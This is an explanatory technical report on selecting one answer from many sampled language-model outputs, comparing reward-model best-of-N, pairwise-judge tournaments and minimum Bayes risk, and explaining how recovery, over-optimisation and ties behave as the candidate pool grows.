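# Choosing the best of many AI outputs: reward-model scoring, pairwise judging and minimum Bayes risk as the number of candidates grows

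## The selection problem and what it means for a selector to hold up

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a range of likely ones. The same question can therefore produce different answers, some of which may be right and others wrong. Repeated sampling uses this variation by sending the model the same prompt many times and picking one of the answers to return. The survey *Generative AI Act II* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) calls this parallel sampling and counts it among four main ways of using more computation on a question after training.

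The *generator* is the model that produces the answers. Its answers to one prompt form the *candidate pool*, and N is the number of candidates in the pool. A *selector* is any procedure that picks one candidate from the pool.

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer. If a generator solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a pool of 20 independent attempts contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The gain is smaller on real problem sets, because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves an average problem from the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, 96% of ten-answer pools would contain a correct answer. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of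 the 128 problems tested. Adding a candidate still never makes the best answer in the pool worse, because the previous best stays in the pool.

The answer returned to the user has no such guarantee. A selector has to identify the best candidate, and each extra candidate might be excellent or could be a bad answer that looks excellent.

Three kinds of selector are in common use.

In *isolated scoring*, the scorer rates each candidate without access to the others. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, trained mostly on human or AI preferences to output a number for how good an answer is. *Best-of-N* returns the candidate with the highest score.

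A *pairwise judge* is a language model that receives two candidates together and picks the better one. Its picks can determine a single winner through a *knockout*, in which losers drop out round by round, or a *round robin*, in which the judge compares every pair and the candidate with the most wins is selected.

*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) returns the candidate with the highest average agreement with the other candidates, without judging quality. A *utility function* measures the agreement between two candidates, and it can be anything from word overlap to a trained similarity model.

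### Available answers and returned answers

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between how often the candidates include a correct answer and how often a selector picks one. They drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. As the number of candidates grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tested three selectors: a majority vote over final answers (the special case of MBR in which two candidates agree fully or not at all), a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement from any selector over the same range was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

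That result came from a generator and a reward model that are both weak by present standards. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured the gap again on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks graded pass or fail by hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight patches for each task, and at least one patch passed on 79.0% of the tasks. A selector that combined votes on single patches with pairwise comparisons, without access to the hidden tests, returned a passing patch on 76.4%, only 2.6 percentage points lower. Of the tasks the system still failed, 89% had no passing patch for any selector to choose.

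These results do not show that the gap has closed, because they come from eight candidates rather than 10,000, and more than two thirds of these patches were correct to begin with, which makes picking a good one fairly easy. The gap reappears with a weaker generator. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The pool contained a correct answer for 88% of the problems, but the majority vote returned one for 45%.

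For tasks with right and wrong answers, Iyengar writes the probability that the returned answer is correct as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks a correct one when one exists. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both factors on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, using a small generator and a trained scorer. A correct candidate existed for 48.8% of the problems, and the scorer picked one in 58.9% of those cases, giving a final accuracy of 28.7%.

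They also give an example of the second factor failing. On one multiple-choice question with the correct answer J, three of eight candidates ended in A, one in J, one in F, and three contained no readable answer, so the majority vote returned A. More sampling raises the first factor or leaves it unchanged but can lower the second, so the returned answer gets better only if the first rises faster than the second falls.

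### Oracle selection, random choice and recovery

A selector's performance is judged on a scale from random choice, which picks a candidate without regard to quality, to *oracle selection*, which always picks the truly best candidate in the pool. Oracle selection is the ceiling for any selector. Nobody can deploy it, because it requires knowing every candidate's true quality, but researchers can compute it afterwards on test problems.

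Write q for the true quality of a candidate: 1 or 0 where answers are right or wrong, a rating where quality comes in degrees. Averaged over prompts and pools,

- O(N) = the highest q in a pool of N candidates (oracle selection),
- R = the mean q of the candidates in the pool (random choice),
- S(N) = the q of the candidate the selector returns.

R does not depend on N, because a random member of a large pool is on average no better than a single sample. *Recovery* is the share of the possible gain that the selector achieves:

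recovery(N) = (S(N) − R) / (O(N) − R)

A recovery of 1 means the selector matches the oracle, and 0 means it does no better than picking at random. Negative values, which mean it does worse than random, also occur.

For right-or-wrong tasks, O(N) is simply the share of problems with a correct candidate in the pool, which many papers call coverage or pass@N.

The ratio depends heavily on which baseline counts as zero. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a recovery of 78.3% for their software-repair selector, with zero set at a separate single run that solved 67.0% of the tasks. A random patch from the actual pools passes 68.4% of the time, and using that as zero lowers the recovery to about 75%. The choice of baseline matters more in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten judge models and set zero at the greedy answer, the one a generator gives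 when it always takes the most likely next token. Greedy answers were better than typical random samples, so random choice scored −0.193 on this scale, and a judge that scores zero is already better than random choice. The best judge scored only 0.177.

Recovery is also unstable when its denominator, the oracle's gain over the baseline, is small. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) sampled five answers per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. All five answers were the same in 87.5% of the pools, and oracle selection beat the first sample by only 3.03 points. A language-model selector scored 1.68 points below the first sample, which is a small loss but gives a recovery of −55%.

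Recovery is also a net figure, so replacing a right first answer with a wrong one lowers it. In Hu's results on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, oracle selection scored 11.74 points higher than the first sample. A selector that ran the problem's public tests replaced a wrong first answer with a right one 235 times in 2,888 and never did the reverse, for a recovery of 69%. A language model that chose by reading the code made 199 such corrections but also replaced 98 right answers with wrong ones, so its recovery was 30%.

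Finally, the ceiling itself can be overestimated. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) points out that a maximum over noisy estimates is biased upwards, because the candidate rated best is partly the one with the luckiest rating. On open-ended tasks, where quality is measured by human or automatic ratings, the measured oracle therefore overstates what any selector could achieve. Tests are more consistent than ratings, but Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of repair tasks, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

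### Drawing the curve

The natural picture of a selector is a curve of the returned answer's quality against N. Generating fresh pools for every N would be expensive and would add noise, so researchers usually draw the whole curve from one large pool per prompt:

1. Sample M candidates for each prompt, with M at least as large as the largest N of interest, and record the true quality of each one.
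2. For a given N, draw many random subsets of N candidates from the M.
3. Run the selector on each subset and note the true quality of its pick.
4. Average over subsets and prompts, then move to the next N.

Brown and colleagues used 100 subsets at each size. Reward scores, pairwise verdicts and similarities take the most compute, but they can be computed once, stored and reused, so only the final choice has to be rerun on each subset. Every selector also chooses from the same candidates, so a difference between two curves comes from the selectors rather than from one having better candidates.

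For oracle selection on right-or-wrong tasks there is no need to draw subsets at all. If c of the M candidates are correct, the chance that a random subset of N contains at least one of them is

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct candidates out of 8, a subset of 4 contains a correct one with probability 1 − 15/70, about 79%.

The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. As N approaches M, the subsets overlap more, and at N = M there is only one subset, so the last point depends on a single pool per prompt, even if the curve looks smooth.

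Sunkaraneni and colleagues plotted such curves using eight saved answers to each of 1,319 word problems in GSM-Plus. A single answer was right 49.1% of the time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with recovery in brackets. Recovery in the two right-hand columns was calculated for this report from the rounded percentages.

| N | Oracle selection | Pairwise judge | Isolated yes/no votes | Majority vote |
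|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6 | 60.2 (77%) | 57.0 (54%) | 49.6 (3%) |
| 4 | 75.0 | 69.7 (80%) | 61.2 (47%) | 59.7 (41%) |
| 8 | 83.6 | 75.5 (77%) | 62.8 (40%) | 66.9 (52%) |

All three selectors improve with every doubling, but they differ in recovery, the share of the possible gain that each one keeps. The pairwise judge *tracks the oracle*, meaning that its recovery stays roughly constant as the possible gain grows (the variation between 77% and 80% is well within the margin of error). Its distance from the ceiling still widens from 3.4 points to 8.1, because a constant share of a larger gain leaves a larger remainder. The majority vote starts with almost no recovery, since two voters can only agree or tie, and catches up later.

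When judging each answer in isolation, the judge could only vote yes or no. By N = 8, several candidates tied for the top score in 93% of cases, which left little basis for choosing between them. A scorer with a finer scale might not have this problem, so we shouldn't judge isolated scoring in general by this result.

Accuracy can still level off when scores are on a fine scale. If a generator is right one time in five, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then out of 100 candidates, on average 18 are correct and accepted, and 8 are wrong and accepted. When at least one candidate is accepted, a system that picks at random among those accepted is right 18 times in 26, or 69% of the time, however many candidates it draws. By Iyengar's formula for this case, the returned answer is right 54% of the time with five candidates and 69% with twenty, while oracle selection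 goes from 67% to 99%. Picking the top-scoring answer instead of any accepted one changes the limit but doesn't remove it. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that, for a scorer with a fixed set of possible scores, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with the highest score that ever occurs.

How low the curve settles depends on the selector's errors, and moderate errors reduce accuracy a lot. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment on 512 GSM8K questions with 32 saved answers each. Random choice was right 20.9% of the time and a perfect checker 77.2%. Randomly flipping 10% of the perfect checker's verdicts lowered its accuracy to 53.1%, a recovery of 57%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, a recovery of 14%. A checker that tested only whether the answer had the right format was right 21.3% of the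 time. Format is an example of an *artefact*, a feature of a candidate or a pool that changes the selector's choice without reflecting quality.

The third shape is *declining*, where the returned answer gets worse as the pool grows. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show that the two ends of the best-of-N curve depend on different things. The change from one candidate to two depends on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. With very many candidates, the result depends only on whether correct or incorrect answers get the very highest scores. The curve can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, dip before it rises, or rise before it falls. The last of these is the familiar pattern of *over-optimisation*, in which the selected answer's score keeps rising but its true quality doesn't.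 Results can also decline with selectors that don't use reward models. On CommonGen, where a sentence must contain a list of required words, Sunkaraneni and colleagues scored 80.5% with the first answer but 73.0% when a selector based on pairwise comparison chose from five.

A selector holds up if its recovery stays level or rises as N grows. A good result at N = 2 or 4 is weak evidence of that, because recovery that follows an inverted U also rises at first.

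### An invented pool

A small example makes each selector easier to follow by hand. Its numbers are made up, so they aren't evidence of how well any selector works. The example starts with five candidate answers to the same prompt, A to E, and adds a sixth, F, when the pool grows.

| Candidate | True quality | Reward score | Place in the pairwise judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.9 | 2 |
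| B | 6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 1.1 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 0.7 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| F (arrives later) | 2 | 2.4 | 6 |

E is long and confident, and the pairwise judge prefers it to every other candidate. The judge ranks the others in the order A, B, C, D, F.

MBR also needs a similarity for each pair of candidates. B, C and D have much the same meaning, with similarities of 0.8 between B and C, 0.7 between B and D, and 0.6 between C and D. A has a similarity of 0.3 with each of those three. Every pair that includes E or F has a similarity of 0.1.

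With five candidates, random choice is worth 5.6 on average and oracle selection 8. Recovery is therefore 1 for returning A, about 0.17 for B or C, −0.25 for D and about −1.08 for E. Adding F leaves the oracle at 8 but lowers the average of this particular pool to 5, so recovery rises to about 0.33 for B or C and about −0.67 for E, and is −1 for F.

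## Reward-model best-of-N: scoring each answer alone

Best-of-N uses comparisons only in training. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, and the finished model then scores each candidate separately.

### From preference pairs to a score

Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer an annotator (a person or another model) preferred. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next word. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

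P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. For each labelled pair, the training loss is

loss = −log P(the preferred answer beats the other one)

Training lowers this loss on average, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly have the most influence.

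Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, explain the Bradley-Terry formula with a model of how annotators choose between two answers. An answer's utility to the annotator is its reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right side), the formula follows exactly.

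The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the training data don't fix a zero point. An answer that scores 1.9 ranks above one that scores lower, but it may still not be good enough to return. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of selected answers that fell short of a minimum standard more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. They also collected labels in which annotators could reject every answer, which puts the zero point at the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A system that used this line to decide when to stop or decline to answer made 70% fewer such mistakes.

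### Taking the maximum

In the invented pool, best-of-N returns A from the first five candidates, giving a recovery of 1. Adding F lowers recovery to −1, because best-of-N returns F, whose score of 2.4 is higher than A's 1.9.

A's score did not change. The reward model scores each candidate alone, so a new candidate can't change the existing scores or reorder the old candidates. It can change the selection only by getting the highest score itself. The top score therefore never falls as the pool grows, and anyone monitoring only the scores would record the switch from A to F as an improvement. The effect on quality depends on which candidates get extremely high scores, and therefore on the reward model's errors.

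### Growth when errors are normal

In the simplest case, a candidate's quality q is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is u = q + e, where the error e is independent of q and normal with mean 0 and variance s². Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is also the expected quality that oracle selection achieves here.

1. Scores have variance 1 + s², so the highest of N scores is on average √(1 + s²) × m(N).
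2. Quality accounts for a share 1 / (1 + s²) of the variance in scores. Candidates with score u therefore have an average quality of u / (1 + s²).
3. Putting the two together, the selected answer has an expected quality of m(N) / √(1 + s²).

With s = 1, this gives about 0.73, 1.25 and 1.66 at N = 4, 16 and 64, against oracle values of 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34. Random choice scores 0, so recovery is 1 / √(1 + s²) at every N, which is 71% for s = 1 and 45% for a much noisier reward model with s = 2. With errors like these, a larger pool never hurts, even when the reward model is poor.

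The score does become misleading. At N = 64 the winner's average score is 3.31, exactly twice its average quality, because half of its lead is luck. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this gap between score and quality regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They point out that this effect can't make quality fall while the score rises, so any such fall must have another cause.

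### Rare errors and errors linked to quality

Suppose a different reward model scores 99% of candidates perfectly and adds ten points to the other 1%, picked at random. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 10² = 1, the same as for normal errors with s = 1. Best-of-N will return a boosted candidate whenever the pool contains one.

The table compares the two reward models. In its last column, the boosted candidates are also bad answers, averaging −1 in quality instead of 0.

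| N | Oracle selection | Normal errors, s = 1 | 1% boosted at random | 1% boosted, bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 | −0.10 |

At N = 4 the model with rare errors looks almost perfect. It would also rank about 99% of random pairs of answers correctly, against 75% for the model with normal errors. But the chance that a pool contains a boosted candidate rises from 4% at N = 4 to 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. By N = 64 the model with rare errors is the worse of the two, and at N = 256 in the last column it does worse than random choice.

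When the boost is random and always the same size, quality eventually recovers as the pool grows. A pool of many thousands contains many boosted candidates, and the reward model ranks those correctly among themselves. Quality does not recover when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, because the largest error keeps growing with the pool.

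Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe how fast the expected maximum of N draws grows with N. If the probability of a value beyond t shrinks like exp(−t^θ), the expected maximum grows like (log N)^(1/θ). Normal variables have θ = 2, so their maximum grows like the square root of log N. With θ = 1/2, the maximum grows like the square of log N. If quality is normal and scoring errors have θ = 1/2, the largest errors soon become much larger than the differences in quality as N grows, and the top score mostly reflects error.

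Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. If the score's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, average quality falls back to that of a random answer. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. The top score in a growing pool of N candidates acts much like a rising threshold, though the two aren't the same.

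Independent errors can therefore erase the whole gain from selection, but in this limit they don't push quality below that of a random answer. Quality falls below that level only when errors are linked to low quality, as in the table's last column or with candidate F.

Real reward models seem to suffer more from errors linked to answer quality than from heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably depend on quality. Length and style are well-known sources of such errors.

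### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

To compare curves, researchers often replace N with a measure of how strongly selection changes the generator's output. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each one. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N × u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection raises the answer's probability. The average of log u under this density is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the factor is log N − (N − 1)/N. This assumes no ties; with ties, the formula is an upper bound. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) credit the bound to Beirami and colleagues in *Best-of-N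 through the Smoothing Lens*.

The divergence is 0.64 at N = 4, 3.2 at N = 64 and about 10 at N = 60,000. The formula doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, so the divergence measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers, whether towards good answers or bad ones.

Gao and colleagues used this scale for the first careful measurement of over-optimisation. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the answers' true quality. They used this model's preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then used best-of-N to select answers with a smaller model and scored the selected answers with the large one.

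Quality rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a random answer fitted the curve

gain = d × (α − βd)

where α sets the initial slope and β the strength of the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

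The normal-error calculation explains the α term. The expected maximum m(N) grows roughly like √(2 log N), which is proportional to d for large N, so normal errors alone would give a straight line with β = 0. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection picks answers so unlike those in the training data that the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold.

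The formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline can be very slow. A curve that peaks at N = 64 would keep 87% of its peak gain at N = 1,000 and reach zero only at around N = 890,000. The decline is not always this slow, since the invented reward model with rare errors loses its advantage much faster.

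Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on training data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the newest study of this kind. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each one on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this square-root curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A fit to log M explained 99.0%, so the data clearly show that growth is very slow but don't establish its exact form.

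Aouad and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. In their simplified model, quality is normally distributed and each comparison is informative only about the two answers in it. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. Selection based on these data can do no better than picking the best of about 2pM random answers, whose expected quality grows like √(log(2pM)). If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40%. The useful divergence is also limited to roughly log(pM), so N should grow in proportion to the training data. Increasing N beyond that brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

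Both experiments measured quality with a larger reward model, so any errors it shares with human annotators or the small models count as quality in these results.

### When best-of-N is optimal

Theorists have asked whether the reward model or the rule of taking the maximum causes the decline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared best-of-N with the best result any method could guarantee from the same generator and reward model. They describe the situation with two quantities.

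- The *reward error* ε² is the average squared difference between score and true quality, measured on the generator's ordinary answers.
- The *coverage* C measures how much a better source of answers would have to raise the probability of the generator's good answers, averaged over that source's output. If one answer in ten is correct, a source that returns only correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so C = 10.

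With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants, the shortfall of best-of-N against the better source is at most

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The term with C falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The term with √(N × ε²) rises, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the reward model's errors are concentrated in the answers best-of-N tends to pick, the average squared error among returned answers can be N times that of single samples. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which quality falls this way.

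The best N balances the two parts. Even then, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which has to be large to find good answers and small to avoid the reward model's errors.

This disadvantage disappears for tasks with right and wrong answers. A source that returns only correct answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, so no rare answer needs a much larger boost than the rest. Best-of-N is then close to optimal if N is chosen well, which is hard because the best N can differ from prompt to prompt and isn't known in advance.

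In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the reward model mattered a great deal. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer GSM8K problems and used each of four reward models to choose the best of 8,192 answers. The weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. Accuracy at N = 8,192 alone doesn't show whether those three would have done better with fewer candidates.

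Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, objected to using squared error to measure a reward model's quality. Doubling every score changes the squared error but leaves best-of-N's choices the same. Annotators also usually supply only comparisons, so true quality may have no meaningful numerical scale. They instead measured the *pairwise error*, the share of random pairs of answers that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if it is tied in either the model's ranking or the true ranking, but not both. They also judged the returned answer by its win rate, which is how often it is truly better than a random answer from the generator.

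By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, even when quality comes in degrees. The bad cases in the squared-error theory depend on rare answers of exceptionally high quality. Missing one can greatly lower average quality but hardly affects the win rate, because a win by one point counts as much as a win by six. A small pairwise error therefore doesn't guarantee high average quality. Which theory to use depends on whether the size of a mistake matters, as it would in medical advice, where one disastrous answer can outweigh many small improvements.

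Best-of-N can do harm with too large a pool even when the reward model misranks few pairs. Sriraman and Block's bound on the harm from selection grows in proportion to N times the pairwise error. The invented reward model with random boosts misranks about 1% of pairs, so this product is 0.64 at N = 64, roughly in line with the 47% chance of returning a boosted answer. With normal errors and s = 1, the pairwise error is 25% and the bound is already uninformative at N = 4, yet quality keeps rising however large N gets.

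Both theories describe the worst possible arrangement of errors of a given size. The invented reward models have the same squared error, but quality declines for the one with far fewer pairwise errors. An average error measured on ordinary answers can't predict the shape of the curve, so developers have to test the selector at the N they intend to use.

### Softening the maximum

If the highest score is the least trustworthy, a selector can sometimes choose a lower-scoring candidate instead. *Soft best-of-N* picks candidate i at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score of i). This β is a setting of the selector, unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' curve. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

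On the invented pool with β = 1, soft best-of-N picks A 34% of the time from five candidates, and the expected quality is 5.9 instead of 8. When F is added, it picks F 36% of the time, and the expected quality is 4.5 instead of 2. Softening avoids much of the loss from a wrong top score, but it also gives up much of the gain from a right one. With both pools the result is close to random choice because β is so small.

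Aminian and colleagues analysed this selector for scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its divergence from the generator is at most log(N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−β))), which never exceeds β for any N. One term in their bound on the shortfall arises because a soft choice often passes over the best answer, and this term shrinks as β grows. The bound also includes an error measure that moves from the reward model's average squared error at β = 0 towards its single worst error as β increases. An intermediate β can therefore give a better guarantee than always picking the top-scoring answer. If the reward model has no errors, softening the choice only lowers quality.

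They tested the idea on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with up to 256 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter generator. A language-model judge rated how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. The differences were small, since the ratings stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

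Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which sorts the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top N/M, where M is fixed. With M = 16 and N = 1,024, it picks from the 64 highest-scoring candidates. Increasing N makes the cut-off more precise but no stricter, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as the pool grows.

This rule works well on the reward model with random boosts. The top sixteenth includes the boosted 1% of candidates, so the chance of returning a boosted candidate stays at about 16% for any large N. Expected quality settles at about 1.7, higher than ordinary best-of-N reaches at any pool size in the table. With normal errors, however, it settles at about 1.4, while ordinary best-of-N reaches 2.0 at N = 256 and continues to rise. Choosing M also requires much the same knowledge as choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice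 where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

Huang and colleagues' remedy never selects a candidate below a certain score. Above that score, a candidate's chance of selection grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. They prove that this achieves the optimal shortfall for squared error and that its guarantee doesn't get worse with N. On GSM8K it turned the weakest reward model's 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the two best reward models it did slightly worse than ordinary best-of-N, though the differences were within experimental error. Softening the selection rule protects mainly against poor reward models, and improving the reward model helps far more than any change to the rule.

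### Ties in coarse grades

Instead of training a reward model, developers can ask a general language model to grade each answer on its own, say from 1 to 10. Many candidates then tie, as they do with the yes/no votes on GSM-Plus. Trained reward models mostly avoid such ties.

A trained reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare. Training also discourages ties. A tie on a labelled pair gives a predicted probability of 50% and a loss of log 2, about 0.69, which training lowers by moving the two scores apart. A grading model must choose its verdict from a short list of words or numbers, and it may never have been penalised in training for giving two different answers the same grade.

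Ties matter more as the pool grows. Suppose a grader gives its top grade to exactly the best 10% of answers. A pool of eight contains at least two top-grade answers 19% of the time, and a pool of 64 does 99% of the time. If quality follows a standard normal distribution and the selector picks at random among the top-grade answers, the expected quality of the returned answer levels off at about 1.75, while oracle selection reaches 2.34 at N = 64 and keeps rising. The plateau occurs because the grader identifies the top tenth correctly but can't rank the answers within it.

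In this example, picking at random among the tied answers is the same as Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 10. A coarse scale therefore softens the maximum unintentionally. This limits both the damage from rare errors and the gain, and the amount of softening depends on the grader's scoring habits rather than on a deliberate choice.

A finer scale helps only if the grader can use it reliably. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write criteria for a prompt, assess each answer against them and grade it from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. They chose half points to make the grades less coarse. In early tests, steps of 0.1 often produced grades that the written assessment didn't support. Averaging several grades of the same answer adds intermediate values and reduces noise. The model's average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 77.4% with one grade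 to 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four, using two and four times the grading computation.

Extra decimal places in a trained reward model's scores don't prove that it can distinguish answers that finely. When two answers score 1.9001 and 1.9000, the difference may be pure noise, and choosing the higher score is then no better than tossing a coin. If the difference comes from an artefact, choosing the higher score is worse than a coin toss, because the selector will favour that artefact whenever good answers are nearly tied.

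## Pairwise judging: knockout and round-robin tournaments

A pairwise judge compares two candidates, usually writing out some reasoning before it answers "first", "second" or, if the instructions allow, "tie". Each verdict covers only one pair, so the selector also needs rules for choosing which pairs to compare and for combining the verdicts to pick one winner.

### Tournament formats

A knockout has three steps.

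1. Put the candidates into random pairs. If their number is odd, one candidate advances unopposed.
2. Ask the judge about each pair, once or several times. The candidate with more votes advances.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates until only one is left.

A round robin keeps every candidate to the end.

1. Ask the judge about every pair in the pool.
2. Give a candidate one point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss.
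3. Return the candidate with the highest average.

In a knockout, one unlucky verdict can eliminate the best candidate, while in a round robin that candidate loses only one point. The number of pairs in a round robin grows with the square of the number of candidates, so a selector may compare each candidate with only a few random opponents. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that four or five opponents each were enough to match a full round robin among 16 candidates.

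Other selectors choose opponents more carefully. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar results. Every candidate first meets a minimum number of opponents, and later rounds pair candidates next to each other in the current ranking. The judge rates both answers from 1 to 10, and a wide win counts for more than a narrow one.

In *champion-against-challenger* selection, the first candidate starts as champion, each new candidate in turn challenges the current champion, and the winner stays on. This is suitable when we don't know in advance how many answers a system will have time to generate. Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which four new candidates play a knockout and the winner meets the current champion.

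All of these formats need a rule for answer order, because a judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. A round robin can give each tied answer half a point, but a knockout still has to advance one of them. Chen and colleagues choose it at random. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes four votes per match and advances the second candidate after a 2–2 split, which is fair only if the candidates are ordered at random. The votes can also come from different judges, as in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), where each judge assesses a different aspect of the answers.

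### The invented pool

The judge in the invented pool ranks the candidates E, A, B, C, D, F, from best to worst. Suppose a knockout among candidates A to E starts by pairing A with E and B with C, while D advances unopposed. E and B win. E then beats B while D again has no opponent, and E beats D in the final. When F joins, it loses to D in the first round, and the rest of the knockout is unchanged.

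In the round robin, E wins four matches, A three, B two, C one and D none. Adding F gives each of them one more win. In champion-against-challenger selection, E becomes champion as soon as it enters and never loses. With or without F, E therefore wins every format, and the result is worse than random choice.

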